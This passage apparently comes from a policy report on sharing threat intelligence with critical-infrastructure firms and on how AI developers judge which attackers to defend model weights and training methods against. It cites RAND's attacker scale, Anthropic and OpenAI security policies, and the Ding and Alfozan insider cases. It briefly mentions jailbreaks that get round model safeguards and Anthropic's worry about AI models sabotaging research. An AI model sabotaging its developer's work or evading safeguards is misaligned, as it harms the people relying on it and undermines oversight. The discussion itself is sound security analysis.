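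Foreign ownership affects the company's clearance rather than the employee's. The government considers a company under foreign influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct its management in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. This power can come from shares, contracts or the right to choose directors. The company can't get a facility clearance until DCSA or another responsible agency is satisfied that the risk is under control.

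The usual remedy for foreign ownership is an agreement that limits what the owner can do. The company must also form a Government Security Committee to make sure the company has rules to protect classified information and investigates breaches. DCSA trains the directors and trustees who operate these agreements. These requirements are a heavy burden for a company that only wants to keep a few threat assessments.

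Foreign ownership is an obstacle for large companies as well as small ones. Two of the six largest US freight railroads in 2023 were Canadian. An American security chief at such a company may still be able to get a personal clearance through DHS. The 2018 version of DHS's form recorded the applicant's citizenship but had no entry for the nationality of the company's owners. She would then have to go to government sites to read classified material.

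Staff turnover is a more ordinary problem. When a cleared manager leaves, the company loses her access and whatever she remembers from briefings, since she could not leave a written record at the office. Suppose each of the three managers stays for three years after getting a clearance, and the company nominates a replacement only on the day she leaves. If the replacement waits 197 days for a clearance, each post would be without a cleared person about 15 percent of the time, and all three posts would be covered at once only about 61 percent of the time.

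The government has tried to make clearances easier to move. With some exceptions, the law requires agencies to accept one another's investigations and decisions, and DHS uses its nomination form to transfer or reinstate a clearance when someone changes company. But in GAO's *Actions Needed to Improve the Transfer of Personnel Security Clearances*, 28 of 31 agencies said that computer systems sometimes lacked the information they needed to accept another agency's clearance. Contractors also complained that agencies did not keep them informed when a transfer was late.

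Agencies are also replacing periodic reinvestigations with continuous automated record checks, which should reduce paperwork for people who keep their clearances but won't help new nominees. The company can do more about turnover by asking DHS to nominate a deputy for each post before anyone leaves. DHS may refuse because it would be clearing six people at one company, and because the official who writes the justification must explain why a deputy needs the information now.

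## Using sector information-sharing centers

Most electricity companies will never have three managers with security clearances, and those that do can't share what the managers learn with anyone else. A utility can also join its industry's information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). The center's staff collect reports of attacks and suspicious events from member companies, look for patterns, and send their findings to all members. Nearly all of this information is unclassified, so companies can pass it straight to the administrators and guards who have to act on it.

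Sector information-sharing centers distribute warnings and indicators well, but they rarely share the capability assessments that operators need to decide how strong their defences should be. This is partly because of where the centers' information comes from and partly because so many people receive it.

### From one utility's report to everyone's bulletin

The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) has served the North American power industry since 1999. Its chief executive told a House subcommittee that the center had more than 1,900 member and partner organisations (Ball, 2025, *Testimony of Michael Ball*). Its members account for over 85 percent of the continent's electricity meters.

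A night-shift administrator at a small utility might notice someone trying hundreds of passwords on the system that lets engineers log in from home. She can't tell from her own logs whether this is a lone amateur or part of a campaign against power companies. She can call the watch desk at E-ISAC, the electricity sector's information-sharing center, at any hour. She can also send an email or post on the members' website, with or without her company's name. In its *Information Sharing Guide* (2026), E-ISAC asks members to report early, even if they know little, so that its staff can compare reports and spot trends.

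The staff analyse the report, add advice and post it for the other members. They first remove anything that identifies the company, unless it has agreed to be named. Members can have indicators fed directly into their security software. When the industry needs to act at once, the center sends a bulletin and holds a conference call, often within hours of the event.

Members handle shared information under the Traffic Light Protocol, a widely used convention on how far recipients may pass it on. Red restricts it to the people in the meeting or the message's direct recipients. Amber lets recipients share it within their own organisation and with clients who need it to protect themselves. Green opens it to the wider industry but not to the public, and clear sets no limit. Unlike classification levels, these labels carry no criminal penalties, so a member who forwards an amber bulletin to a journalist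 risks losing the other members' trust rather than prosecution.

Companies also care who runs the center. Members run most of these centers, but the E-ISAC is a division of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which enforces mandatory security standards for the high-voltage grid. A utility might hesitate to describe its own mistake to a colleague of its inspector. NERC therefore keeps the center separate from its enforcement programme under a code of conduct, and the center's staff do no compliance reviews. A critic quoted in E&E News' *Grid's 'town crier' separates cyber signal from noise* still called the center "notoriously inefficient" and thought it could do much more outside NERC. But the connection also gives the center's warnings more force, because with some alerts NERC can require companies to report their progress in fixing the problem, which a purely voluntary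 organization could not do.

Another weakness of some centers is their dependence on federal money. The Multi-State ISAC provides round-the-clock monitoring and threat intelligence to state and local governments. In a letter published by Senate Democrats (2026), Senator Charles Schumer complained that DHS had suspended the center's congressionally mandated funding the year before. DHS said it planned to move to a "new model" of support.

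### Comparing utility traffic with government intelligence

The E-ISAC also manages the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), which applies classified intelligence to private networks. The Department of Energy developed CRISP with electric utilities and handed its management to the private sector in 2014. Each participating utility installs a device that collects data from its IT network. Analysts, including some at the department's national laboratories, use unclassified and classified tools to search the data from all the utilities. They send alerts to the whole industry and brief a utility individually when they find something that concerns it.

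For example, an informant might tell the government that hackers in Norland, a fictional country, control a server at a certain network address. If the government published the address, Norland would know that someone had found the server and might identify the informant. Analysts can instead search the utilities' traffic for the address and find that a computer at one company contacted the server on four nights in March. They need only tell that company which computer to disconnect. The company doesn't learn how the analysts knew, and Norland sees only that one victim has cleaned up one machine.

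CRISP has spread much further than Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, CISA's similar service. *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities* (Behr, 2016) reported that CRISP had reached several dozen large utilities serving three-quarters of the American population. In December 2025, Ball said that CRISP's participants covered more than 90 percent of US customers.

CRISP's coverage looks better when measured by customers than by companies, because a few large utilities serve most people. Behr reported that more than a thousand smaller utilities lacked the money or skills to use CRISP fully, and that the Energy Department was working on a cheaper version. Nine years later, Ball was still asking Congress to fund programmes for smaller utilities. CRISP charges participants a fee, but the E-ISAC's guide does not list the amount. Other E-ISAC members receive CRISP's indicators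 with company names removed, but must search their own logs for matches.

CRISP's best published result concerns Volt Typhoon, the Chinese state hacking group. CRISP began reporting on the group to participants in October 2022, seven months before Microsoft and CISA made it public in May 2023. The claim comes from Ball, who runs the programme and was asking for money. He did not tell Congress how many utilities found intruders or what they did about them. He also noted that no cyber attack is known to have cut off power in North America, but that can't show that CRISP works, since an attacker may have chosen to wait.

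CRISP's devices monitor the IT networks that utilities use for office work, but not the separate systems that control substations. Some utilities were uneasy about the programme, according to E&E News, which described it as one of the few government-linked programmes that actively scan private American networks. Participants keep ownership of their data, and the E-ISAC acts as an intermediary between them and the Energy Department.

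### Who hears the classified part

CRISP participants exchange both classified and unclassified information with the government. The E-ISAC also belongs to the Energy Threat Analysis Center (ETAC), a newer body led by the Energy Department, where electricity companies and government agencies meet regularly in classified and unclassified sessions. The companies and agencies have worked on threats arising from Russia's war in Ukraine, incidents at suppliers and flaws in industrial control equipment. The companies also explain to intelligence analysts how the industry works. ETAC is therefore a small version of the command center that the National Infrastructure Advisory Council has recommended. Ball has asked Congress to authorize ETAC in law.

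Few members can take part in the classified sessions. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), CISA had 1,991 active clearances for private-sector staff across all industries in 2024. If all of them worked in the power industry, there would be about one for each organisation the E-ISAC serves. Other agencies also sponsor clearances, so the real number is higher, but most members still depend on the unclassified information that attendees can pass on.

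The center's ordinary reporting won't supply a capability assessment either. The E-ISAC's guide gives members 19 examples of what to share, from malware and phishing to drones, gunfire and cut wires. Nearly all are things a member would notice at its own company. Analysts can learn from these reports what attackers have done to utilities, but not what capabilities a foreign service has and hasn't yet used. The center also invites members to pass on relevant intelligence assessments, but a member that has seen a good one probably saw it in a classified session and isn't allowed to repeat it.

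An agency with an assessment of Norland would have its own reasons to avoid sharing it through a center this large. The E-ISAC's partners include 22 equipment makers and security firms, and it works with foreign bodies such as Denmark's SektorCERT. A network address soon loses its value whether or not it leaks, but a leaked assessment would show Norland for years what the United States knew.

Operators do get some general information about attackers' capabilities. Ball told Congress that North Korea has used false identities to place thousands of operatives in remote IT jobs, and that Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, had gone undetected in networks for years. An operator could use these facts when it writes down what it assumes about attackers, and plan for both insiders and intruders who stay hidden a long time. But both facts come from discovered campaigns, so they show only the minimum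 that attackers can do.

The E-ISAC comes closest to the subject in its workshops on the "design basis threat," of which it has held more than 25 since 2017. Here the term means a planning method, whereas in nuclear regulation it means an attacker specified by the regulator. A utility identifies the consequences it cannot accept, works through attack scenarios, and picks upgrades that would prevent those consequences. The method covers how to use an assumption about the attacker but not how strong the attacker should be, which the NRC's analysts determine for nuclear plants.

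Banks, like the electricity industry, have a broad center, the Financial Services ISAC, which partners with the E-ISAC. In 2016, several of the largest American banks decided they also needed a much smaller body, the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center, to deal with threats to the financial system as a whole. A handful of large companies can each send cleared staff to one room, which is a far better way to share a capability assessment than a bulletin to thousands of readers. This arrangement leaves out smaller banks, much as CRISP's fee and technical requirements have left out smaller utilities.

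### The government's own exchange

DHS also runs Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that passes indicators from computer to computer without anyone having to write a bulletin. It opened in 2016, after the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 required the department to set up a way to receive threat data from companies. Participants include ISACs, companies, federal agencies, state governments and foreign partners.

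The DHS inspector general reported in September 2024 that participants in CISA's threat-sharing system had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93 percent. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* attributes the drop in volume largely to one federal agency that stopped contributing. The auditors did not name the agency and said only that it had unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system.

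CISA had done little to replace the lost participants. It stopped promoting AIS in May 2022, and the auditors never learned why because they could not get interviews with its senior leaders. One major organisation discovered AIS only through its own research. CISA spent $31 million on information sharing in 2021 and $35 million in 2022, but it had no detailed breakdown and could not tell the auditors what AIS cost.

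The inspector general recommended that CISA recruit and keep participants, and that it document the service's costs. CISA accepted both recommendations and promised a spending plan by the end of 2024 and an evaluation of AIS by July 2025. The inspector general was not fully satisfied, because CISA's reply left out performance measures, which GAO had also found missing from the 2023 plan for the national cyber security strategy.

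A follow-up audit in September 2025 brought the figures up to date.

| Year | All participants | Participants outside the federal government | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one security platform, which joined that March and passes on data from its customers. It supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of those in the federal collection. If it left, AIS would lose most of its volume again, as it did in 2022.

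By 2025 CISA could at least estimate the cost of AIS, at about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants, although ISACs can pass the data on to many more companies. Only ten of the 135 participants the auditors approached answered their questions. All ten called the service useful, but companies that ignore a service are unlikely to answer questions about it. CISA told the auditors it had no near-term plans to end AIS and would finish weighing its costs and benefits by June 30, 2026.

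The number of indicators shared through CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing service is a poor guide to its value because many soon go out of date. CISA's new strategy for the service puts more weight on whether the data is relevant to the companies that receive it.

### The legal cover companies want

The administrator who noticed the password guessing has logs that would help other utilities, but her company's lawyer may not want her to send them. The logs may contain customers' names, and a customer could sue. Rival companies that exchange information privately may face antitrust accusations. Once a federal agency holds the logs, a journalist could request them under freedom of information law.

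The 2015 Act was meant to remove these worries. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), it protects companies from antitrust claims over exchanging cyber security information, and from liability for monitoring their own systems or disclosing personal information related to a threat. It also exempts what they share from public records laws, preserves their trade secrets and legal privilege, and limits what federal agencies may do with the information. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026) adds that the Act overrides conflicting state laws, which matters to companies that operate in many states.

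The protection applies to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", two technical terms in the Act. The inspector general's summary defines an indicator as information that describes or identifies malicious reconnaissance aimed at gathering technical information about a threat or a weakness. The administrator's log easily fits this definition. A conversation about whether Norland could bribe one of the utility's administrators probably does not, because it concerns people and intentions rather than anything found on a network. The Act therefore protects the exchange of indicators far better than the discussion of capabilities.

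### Renewals by the month

The Act's ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025. Legislators had been making progress on a replacement, but the Act lapsed at midnight as the federal government shut down. A funding bill revived it on November 12 and extended it to January 30, 2026. It lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed a law on February 3 that extended it to September 30, 2026 and covered the earlier gap retroactively.

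In August 2026 the Senate voted 90 to 6 for a stopgap funding bill that included another extension of the Act, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs*. The House passed the bill in September, and the Act now runs until December 11, 2026.

It is hard to show that the lapses did much damage. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* describes the first as having only a limited effect on actual sharing. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the Act, as it did, and they might stop during a longer gap. But AIS lost about two-thirds of its participants between 2020 and 2024, while the Act was fully in force. Some companies may need legal protection before they share, but that protection alone isn't enough to make them do so.

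Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that several industry associations argued in a July letter to House leaders that a lapse in the law would threaten Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new clearinghouse for AI and cyber security. Short extensions probably cause harm more slowly. A company can quickly decide whether to send one log, but installing a sensor commits it for years, and its lawyer can promise legal protection only until the next deadline.

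The House has passed a version of the annual defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and require the government to maintain a way of sharing indicators in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Thirty-five business associations asked Congress on November 1 to keep the provision in the final bill.

The Senate's version has no such provision. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, attributes the deadlock to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee. Paul will support a long extension only with new limits on the agency CISA, which he accuses of threatening free speech. The Biden administration denied the charge, and Trump's cyber officials have asked Congress for an extension without conditions.

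By November 17 the defence bill itself was in doubt. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain and politically complicated, and forecast that Democrats would control both chambers in the next Congress. A Democratic majority would end Paul's chairmanship, which might allow a long renewal, but the new Congress does not meet until about three weeks after the Act expires.

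### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

Officials and companies also need to discuss matters that don't fit into an indicator, such as which plants an attacker would choose. For nearly two decades they did this through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). In its official notice, *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006), the Department of Homeland Security listed CIPAC's purposes as planning, coordination, carrying out security programmes and operational work to protect critical assets. Under CIPAC, each industry had a council of companies and a matching council of government agencies.

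DHS cancelled CIPAC in March 2025 and announced its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, on July 1, 2026. ANCHOR-CI's sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils advise the homeland security secretary through the director of CISA. The framework has an initial term of two years, which the secretary may extend (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). Intelligence agencies will be able to take part alongside companies that run water, power and telecommunications systems, according to CyberScoop.

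Companies have objected that DHS left liability protection out of the new ANCHOR-CI charter. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, CIPAC gave participants this protection so executives could discuss incidents in a group without fear of antitrust claims or regulators. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, wants the government to deal with the legal risks that keep companies from talking about sensitive incidents.

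CIPAC's protection may have been narrower than this suggests. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* describes CIPAC as operating outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires federal advisory groups to hold open meetings and publish their records. That exemption keeps discussions private but does not prevent a competitor or regulator from suing a company, though they are less likely to sue over a discussion they never hear about. A company that shares indicators through ANCHOR-CI can presumably still rely on the 2015 Act while that law remains in force.

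Still, lawyers who believe, rightly or wrongly, that the old protection is gone will tell executives to say less. That would do the most harm in classified sessions like the one held under CIPAC in November 2024. An intelligence analyst who describes Norland's methods there can learn which ones matter only if someone from a company admits that a method would work.

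## Setting an AI company's attacker assumption from public evidence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells each plant how strong an attacker it must stop. An AI developer has to decide this for itself, mostly from public material such as a published scale of attackers, court records, press reports and the findings of security companies. This material is fairly good evidence of how thieves approach technology companies, but much weaker evidence of what the most capable spy agencies can do, because their successes seldom become public.

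### What a spy would want from an AI developer

Model weights are the obvious target because a government that copied them would avoid the cost of training and could retrain the model to drop the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, treats stolen weights as one way a small team might get a model's help with a chemical or biological weapon.

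Training methods may be worth more than weights to a state that builds its own models, because a better method improves every later model, while stolen weights go out of date. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this know-how is usually spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories. Someone can pass on an important part in a short conversation or read it off a screen.

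Internal discussions can reveal a company's plans, the weak points in its security, and private facts about its employees. Randy Watt, who runs a firm that assesses companies' security, suggested in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* that spies may look for personal secrets to use for blackmail.

The strength of the attacker that a developer needs to stop depends on which asset it is protecting. Someone stealing weights has to move a very large file out of computers that the developer watches closely, while someone stealing a training method may only have to attend the right meeting and remember it. A developer that uses one attacker assumption for everything may therefore protect its weights well and still lose its methods to a much weaker attacker. An attacker who wants only some of a model's abilities may not need to break in, since it can use distillation,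 the subject of the government's September 2026 advisory.

### RAND's scale of attackers

Most public discussion of these attackers uses the five-level scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). The levels, known as operational capacity levels, run from OC1, the weakest, to OC5, the strongest.

The scale grades individual operations. OC5 means a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable cyber agencies, so a less important operation by the same agency gets a lower grade. To know which grade to expect, a developer therefore has to judge both what a foreign agency can do and how much it wants this particular company's secrets. Public evidence can help with the first, but an agency's priorities are among the things it guards most closely.

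The report also identifies 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at a model's weights. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the security company that Lahav runs, the report estimates how feasible each one is for each category of attacker. A developer can choose a category, look up the attacks that an operation in it could probably carry out, and check its defences against each. The report also sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, with suggested measures for each. A company that says it is aiming for SL4 is telling outsiders roughly which attackers it hopes to stop.

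These estimates are expert judgements, not measured success rates. Readers can compare the estimates for the lower grades with known cases, because security companies investigate many criminal break-ins. The OC5 estimates matter most but are the hardest to check, because a published report can't cite classified operations.

RAND made only minor changes to the report in June 2024, adding acknowledgments, correcting the formatting and extending an appendix. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same five grades to training methods. They found 44 attack vectors in nine categories and proposed five matching levels of protection. They mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people know a complete method.

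Defending against stronger attackers gets expensive for a research company. The lower security levels mostly extend ordinary good practice, but the top two could require isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation, according to the paper.

RAND describes the new framework as a tool for estimating what it would probably take to protect a given method from a given attacker. The company must decide which methods are worth protecting, and the framework can't be used to predict which attacker it will face.

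### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they defend against

Anthropic has published the more detailed account, including which attackers it does not expect to stop. In October 2024 it clarified whom its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, was meant to protect against. The standard covered activists, criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that use broad methods without singling out a target. It excluded state programmes that devise new attack methods, and employees under the control of a highly sophisticated state.

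In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders", according to its policy's changelog. Shortly afterwards it applied the standard for the first time, to its model Claude Opus 4, and described the security measures as protecting weights against non-state threats.

In explaining the change, Anthropic said it was concerned that large numbers of people would get a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around the safeguards, than through theft. Few employees would be able to steal the weights, so leaving those employees out made little difference to that risk. For models that could automate AI research, the company was mainly worried about sabotage by the models themselves.

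This reasoning is sound for the harms it considers, but it doesn't cover a government that steals the weights to strengthen its own AI programme, which is the main reason a spy agency would want them. Anthropic worked out its attacker assumption by asking which thefts would lead to a catastrophe. A planner who instead asked who is likely to attempt a theft would probably put state-controlled employees near the top of the list. Anthropic's recruiters seem to agree. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the company's advertisement for a threat intelligence engineer calls it one of the targets that state attackers and advanced criminal groups want most.

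The current version of the policy, in force since July 8, 2026, no longer defines future security levels as lists of controls. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and recommends that the whole industry do more once models reach certain abilities. For example, if a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, its developer should be able to argue that even well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to succeed. Anthropic says this would probably mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

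Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because a company that paused to improve its defences might fall behind less careful rivals. Its own plan for that level of ability is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models.

Under the policy, developers or countries covered by a credible safety regime also "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". The required defence would then depend on the strongest attacker outside the regime. A company can follow every safety rule and still want its competitor's training methods, so this exclusion makes sense only if the sole worry is a reckless thief.

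For models that could automate most AI research, the industry-wide recommendations go further than SL4 and call for controls that stop even employees with the highest level of access, "up to and including the company's CEO", from misusing the models. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI systems search them for suspicious behavior by insiders. It also planned ambitious research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers, and Anthropic (2026) reported in April that these had begun.

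The company has also started to limit which of its own employees see sensitive information. Until July 2026, it promised in its policy to share complete risk reports with all regular staff. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, and everyone else may get a version with a few passages removed.

After the FBI arrested one of its employees in October 2026, OpenAI said that its security programme guards against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). This was a press statement, not a standard that anyone could test, though it sounds like a stronger assumption than Anthropic's. Like the public text of the nuclear design basis threat, it lists kinds of attacker without saying how large or skilled an attack the defences should withstand. A nuclear plant's regulator holds a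 second document with those figures, but OpenAI has no such regulator. Anthropic's narrower statement is more useful to an outsider because it names attackers its defences might not stop.

### Thefts that ended in a conviction

Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, committed the best-documented theft from an AI developer. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, not model weights. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another.

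In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department said this was the first conviction on espionage charges related to AI.

Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts less than seven months after the verdict and left the trade-secret counts in place. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his order, which held that the evidence could not prove that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. The prosecutors had stressed his application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai,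 but he applied in late 2023, months after the copying.

On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low.

Ding's conviction is therefore for theft and not espionage, so a developer should not cite him as proof that China places agents in AI companies. The ruling doesn't prove the opposite either, because a criminal court requires more certainty than a developer needs when deciding how strong a defence to build. The useful facts for that decision are about how the theft worked. An engineer with an ordinary job moved confidential files out of the company for about a year. Prosecutors also alleged that an intern scanned his badge while he was in China, to make it look as if he was at the office.

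Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". At the sentencing, the judge called it systematic and brazen. Both descriptions could be fair, since Ding, the engineer, stole repeatedly but took few precautions. If someone that careless could take so much, an insider with a spy agency's training and equipment could presumably do better.

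A case from outside the AI industry is better evidence that governments recruit employees of technology companies. The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* accused the two employees of passing users' private information to Saudi officials. A jury found one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, guilty in 2022, and the other left the United States before he could be tried. The Saudi officials wanted to identify their critics, not to copy Twitter's technology. Still, the case is public evidence for assuming that one government might have two insiders at the same company, which many companies would think far-fetched.

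### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, a team that searches OpenAI's offices for surveillance equipment found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. OpenAI said the device was designed to evade detection, with advanced encryption and a hidden way to transfer data. The company used its own AI models to analyse the device, concluded that an employee had planted it a few days earlier, and called in the FBI.

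On October 9, agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

No one has charged Alfozan with spying or charged any foreign government, though prosecutors suggested in October that such charges might follow. In a filing described in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, they said a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They left open whether he wanted to help a government, enrich himself or both. Trying to hire an engineer is legal, and Saudi Arabia has a state-backed AI company that needs engineers.

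By late November the case looked narrower. Prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At a hearing on November 24 they said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer may have such material for his work, so having it doesn't prove theft. The judge granted bail and said there was "no spy story" before the court at that point.

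Developers can learn from the case whatever the verdict. OpenAI said it had no indications that the employee had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, so its controls on those may all have worked while someone recorded its meetings. The search team also found the device within days, which is good evidence that such searches are worth paying for, though it doesn't show whether unsearched rooms had devices too.

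### Claims without public proof

Press reports of approaches to employees are harder to use. Mint's October article describes a training scenario in which a stranger with a child befriends an OpenAI employee at a playground, asks about work and turns out to be a spy. The article does not claim that this happened. People familiar with the training sessions told the reporters that OpenAI had warned staff about offers of money, eavesdropping in cafes and attempts at seduction, and that staff at Anthropic and Google had heard similar warnings. The scenarios show what the companies' security teams worry about. Some may be based on real incidents, but a reader can't tell which.

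NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports a more direct claim from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both companies and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He told a podcast that he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside them. He spoke under his own name and knows how little vetting his employers did, so he is a good witness on hiring. His account supports the claim that a spy could easily get in, but the report gives no evidence that one has.

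Coxon wants mandatory background checks and perhaps limits on hiring foreigners, like those in the defence industry. Checks on everyone with access to model weights seem reasonable. A ban based on nationality would exclude many of developers' best researchers, and it would not reduce the risk from a citizen with debts. An attacker assumption is more useful if it describes the insider's access and how long the insider will wait.

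### What security companies and former officials add

Security companies monitor many customers' networks, so they notice patterns that one victim would miss. Microsoft's findings on Volt Typhoon, for example, are useful to AI developers, who use much of the same office software and cloud services as other organizations. From such reports, a developer can learn which methods attackers have used recently, how long they stayed hidden and how they were detected.

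Security companies' findings are limited because the companies learn only about attacks that their products detect or that customers pay them to investigate. They usually hide the victims' names, which makes the findings hard to check. They also sell protection. Constantin reports that the chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence on state-backed threats, said large technology companies face spying "in the same way" as countries do. He may well be right, but Strider would gain customers if more companies believed it.

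Developers are also hiring people who used to do this work for governments. Ma (2026) reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Huxiu reports that OpenAI hired 22 in 2026 and nine in 2025. OpenAI put a former director of the National Security Agency on its board in 2024, and Anthropic appointed a former deputy director of the CIA to a national security advisory council in 2025.

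A former intelligence officer can explain how an agency chooses its operations, which is missing from reports of past attacks. She may know how many approvals it takes to recruit an employee of a private company, how long a case officer will cultivate someone, and which risks the agency's lawyers or politicians would refuse. She can then rule out attacks that are possible but that no agency would bother with, and add dull ones that an engineer would overlook. However, her experience is mostly with her own country's service, not the foreign ones the developer fears.

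OpenAI now requires its senior security investigators to hold a US security clearance, according to Huxiu, though a clearance alone doesn't entitle them to briefings. The hiring figures are weak evidence about the threat itself, since they only show that the companies expect more spying than they did two years ago.

### Why the known cases are the easy ones

An attack on an AI developer becomes public only if the company notices it and tells someone, and a prosecutor or journalist then pursues it. Skilled attackers are the most likely to be missing from the public record.

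Suppose that 20 careless attackers and 20 skilled ones steal from AI developers, who catch 12 of the careless attackers but only one of the skilled ones. A researcher who later collects the 13 known cases will find that careless attackers committed 12 of them, or 92 percent. She might conclude that skilled attackers are rare, though they committed half the thefts. Any large difference in the chance of getting caught will distort the record in this way.

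The known cases can't establish what multiplier would correct for undetected ones, because the same small number of cases could come from a few attacks and good detection or from many attacks and poor detection. After the arrest at OpenAI, Watt said that "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there," which would mean companies catch about one spy in seven. He offered no data, and if companies caught one in two, there would be only one other spy for each one caught.

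Companies may keep even the attacks they notice private. Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that OpenAI's leaders told staff and the board in April 2023 that a hacker had broken in. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had not reached customers' or partners' data, or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had no links to a foreign government. Some employees feared that China or another state might have been responsible. The account comes from two people familiar with the events and became public about 15 months after staff were told.

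OpenAI's leaders may have judged the hacker correctly, but the FBI was in a better position to check because it could have compared the break-in with others it knew about. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager who had warned them that OpenAI was doing too little to keep out foreign attackers, later said the company had fired him for the warning. OpenAI denies this.

Governments also keep some thefts out of the public record. An intelligence agency that learns of a theft from an informant may prefer to keep watching the thieves rather than have them prosecuted, since a trial could expose the informant. Thefts that agencies know about only through their best sources are therefore especially unlikely to reach court.

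The bias affects the kind of attack as well as the attacker's skill. Ding was an insider, and Alfozan is accused of being one. Insiders leave badge records, uploads and sometimes a device, and investigators can arrest them. A foreign hacker who enters through a supplier's software may leave no trace that the developer recognises, and will probably never stand trial in the United States. So these cases aren't good evidence that insiders are a developer's main problem.

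Prosecutors, security companies and developers seeking government help also have reasons to describe an ordinary theft as the work of a state, as the collapse of Ding's espionage conviction shows. The public record therefore probably contains too few successful state operations and too many doubtful ones. A careful planner would discount unproven stories without lowering the general estimate of what states can do.

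### Writing it down

A developer can still use this evidence if it treats each known case as a minimum. The table shows how a hypothetical developer might do so. The evidence on false identities and on time comes from the electricity industry's testimony to Congress and from what Anthropic has told its investors.

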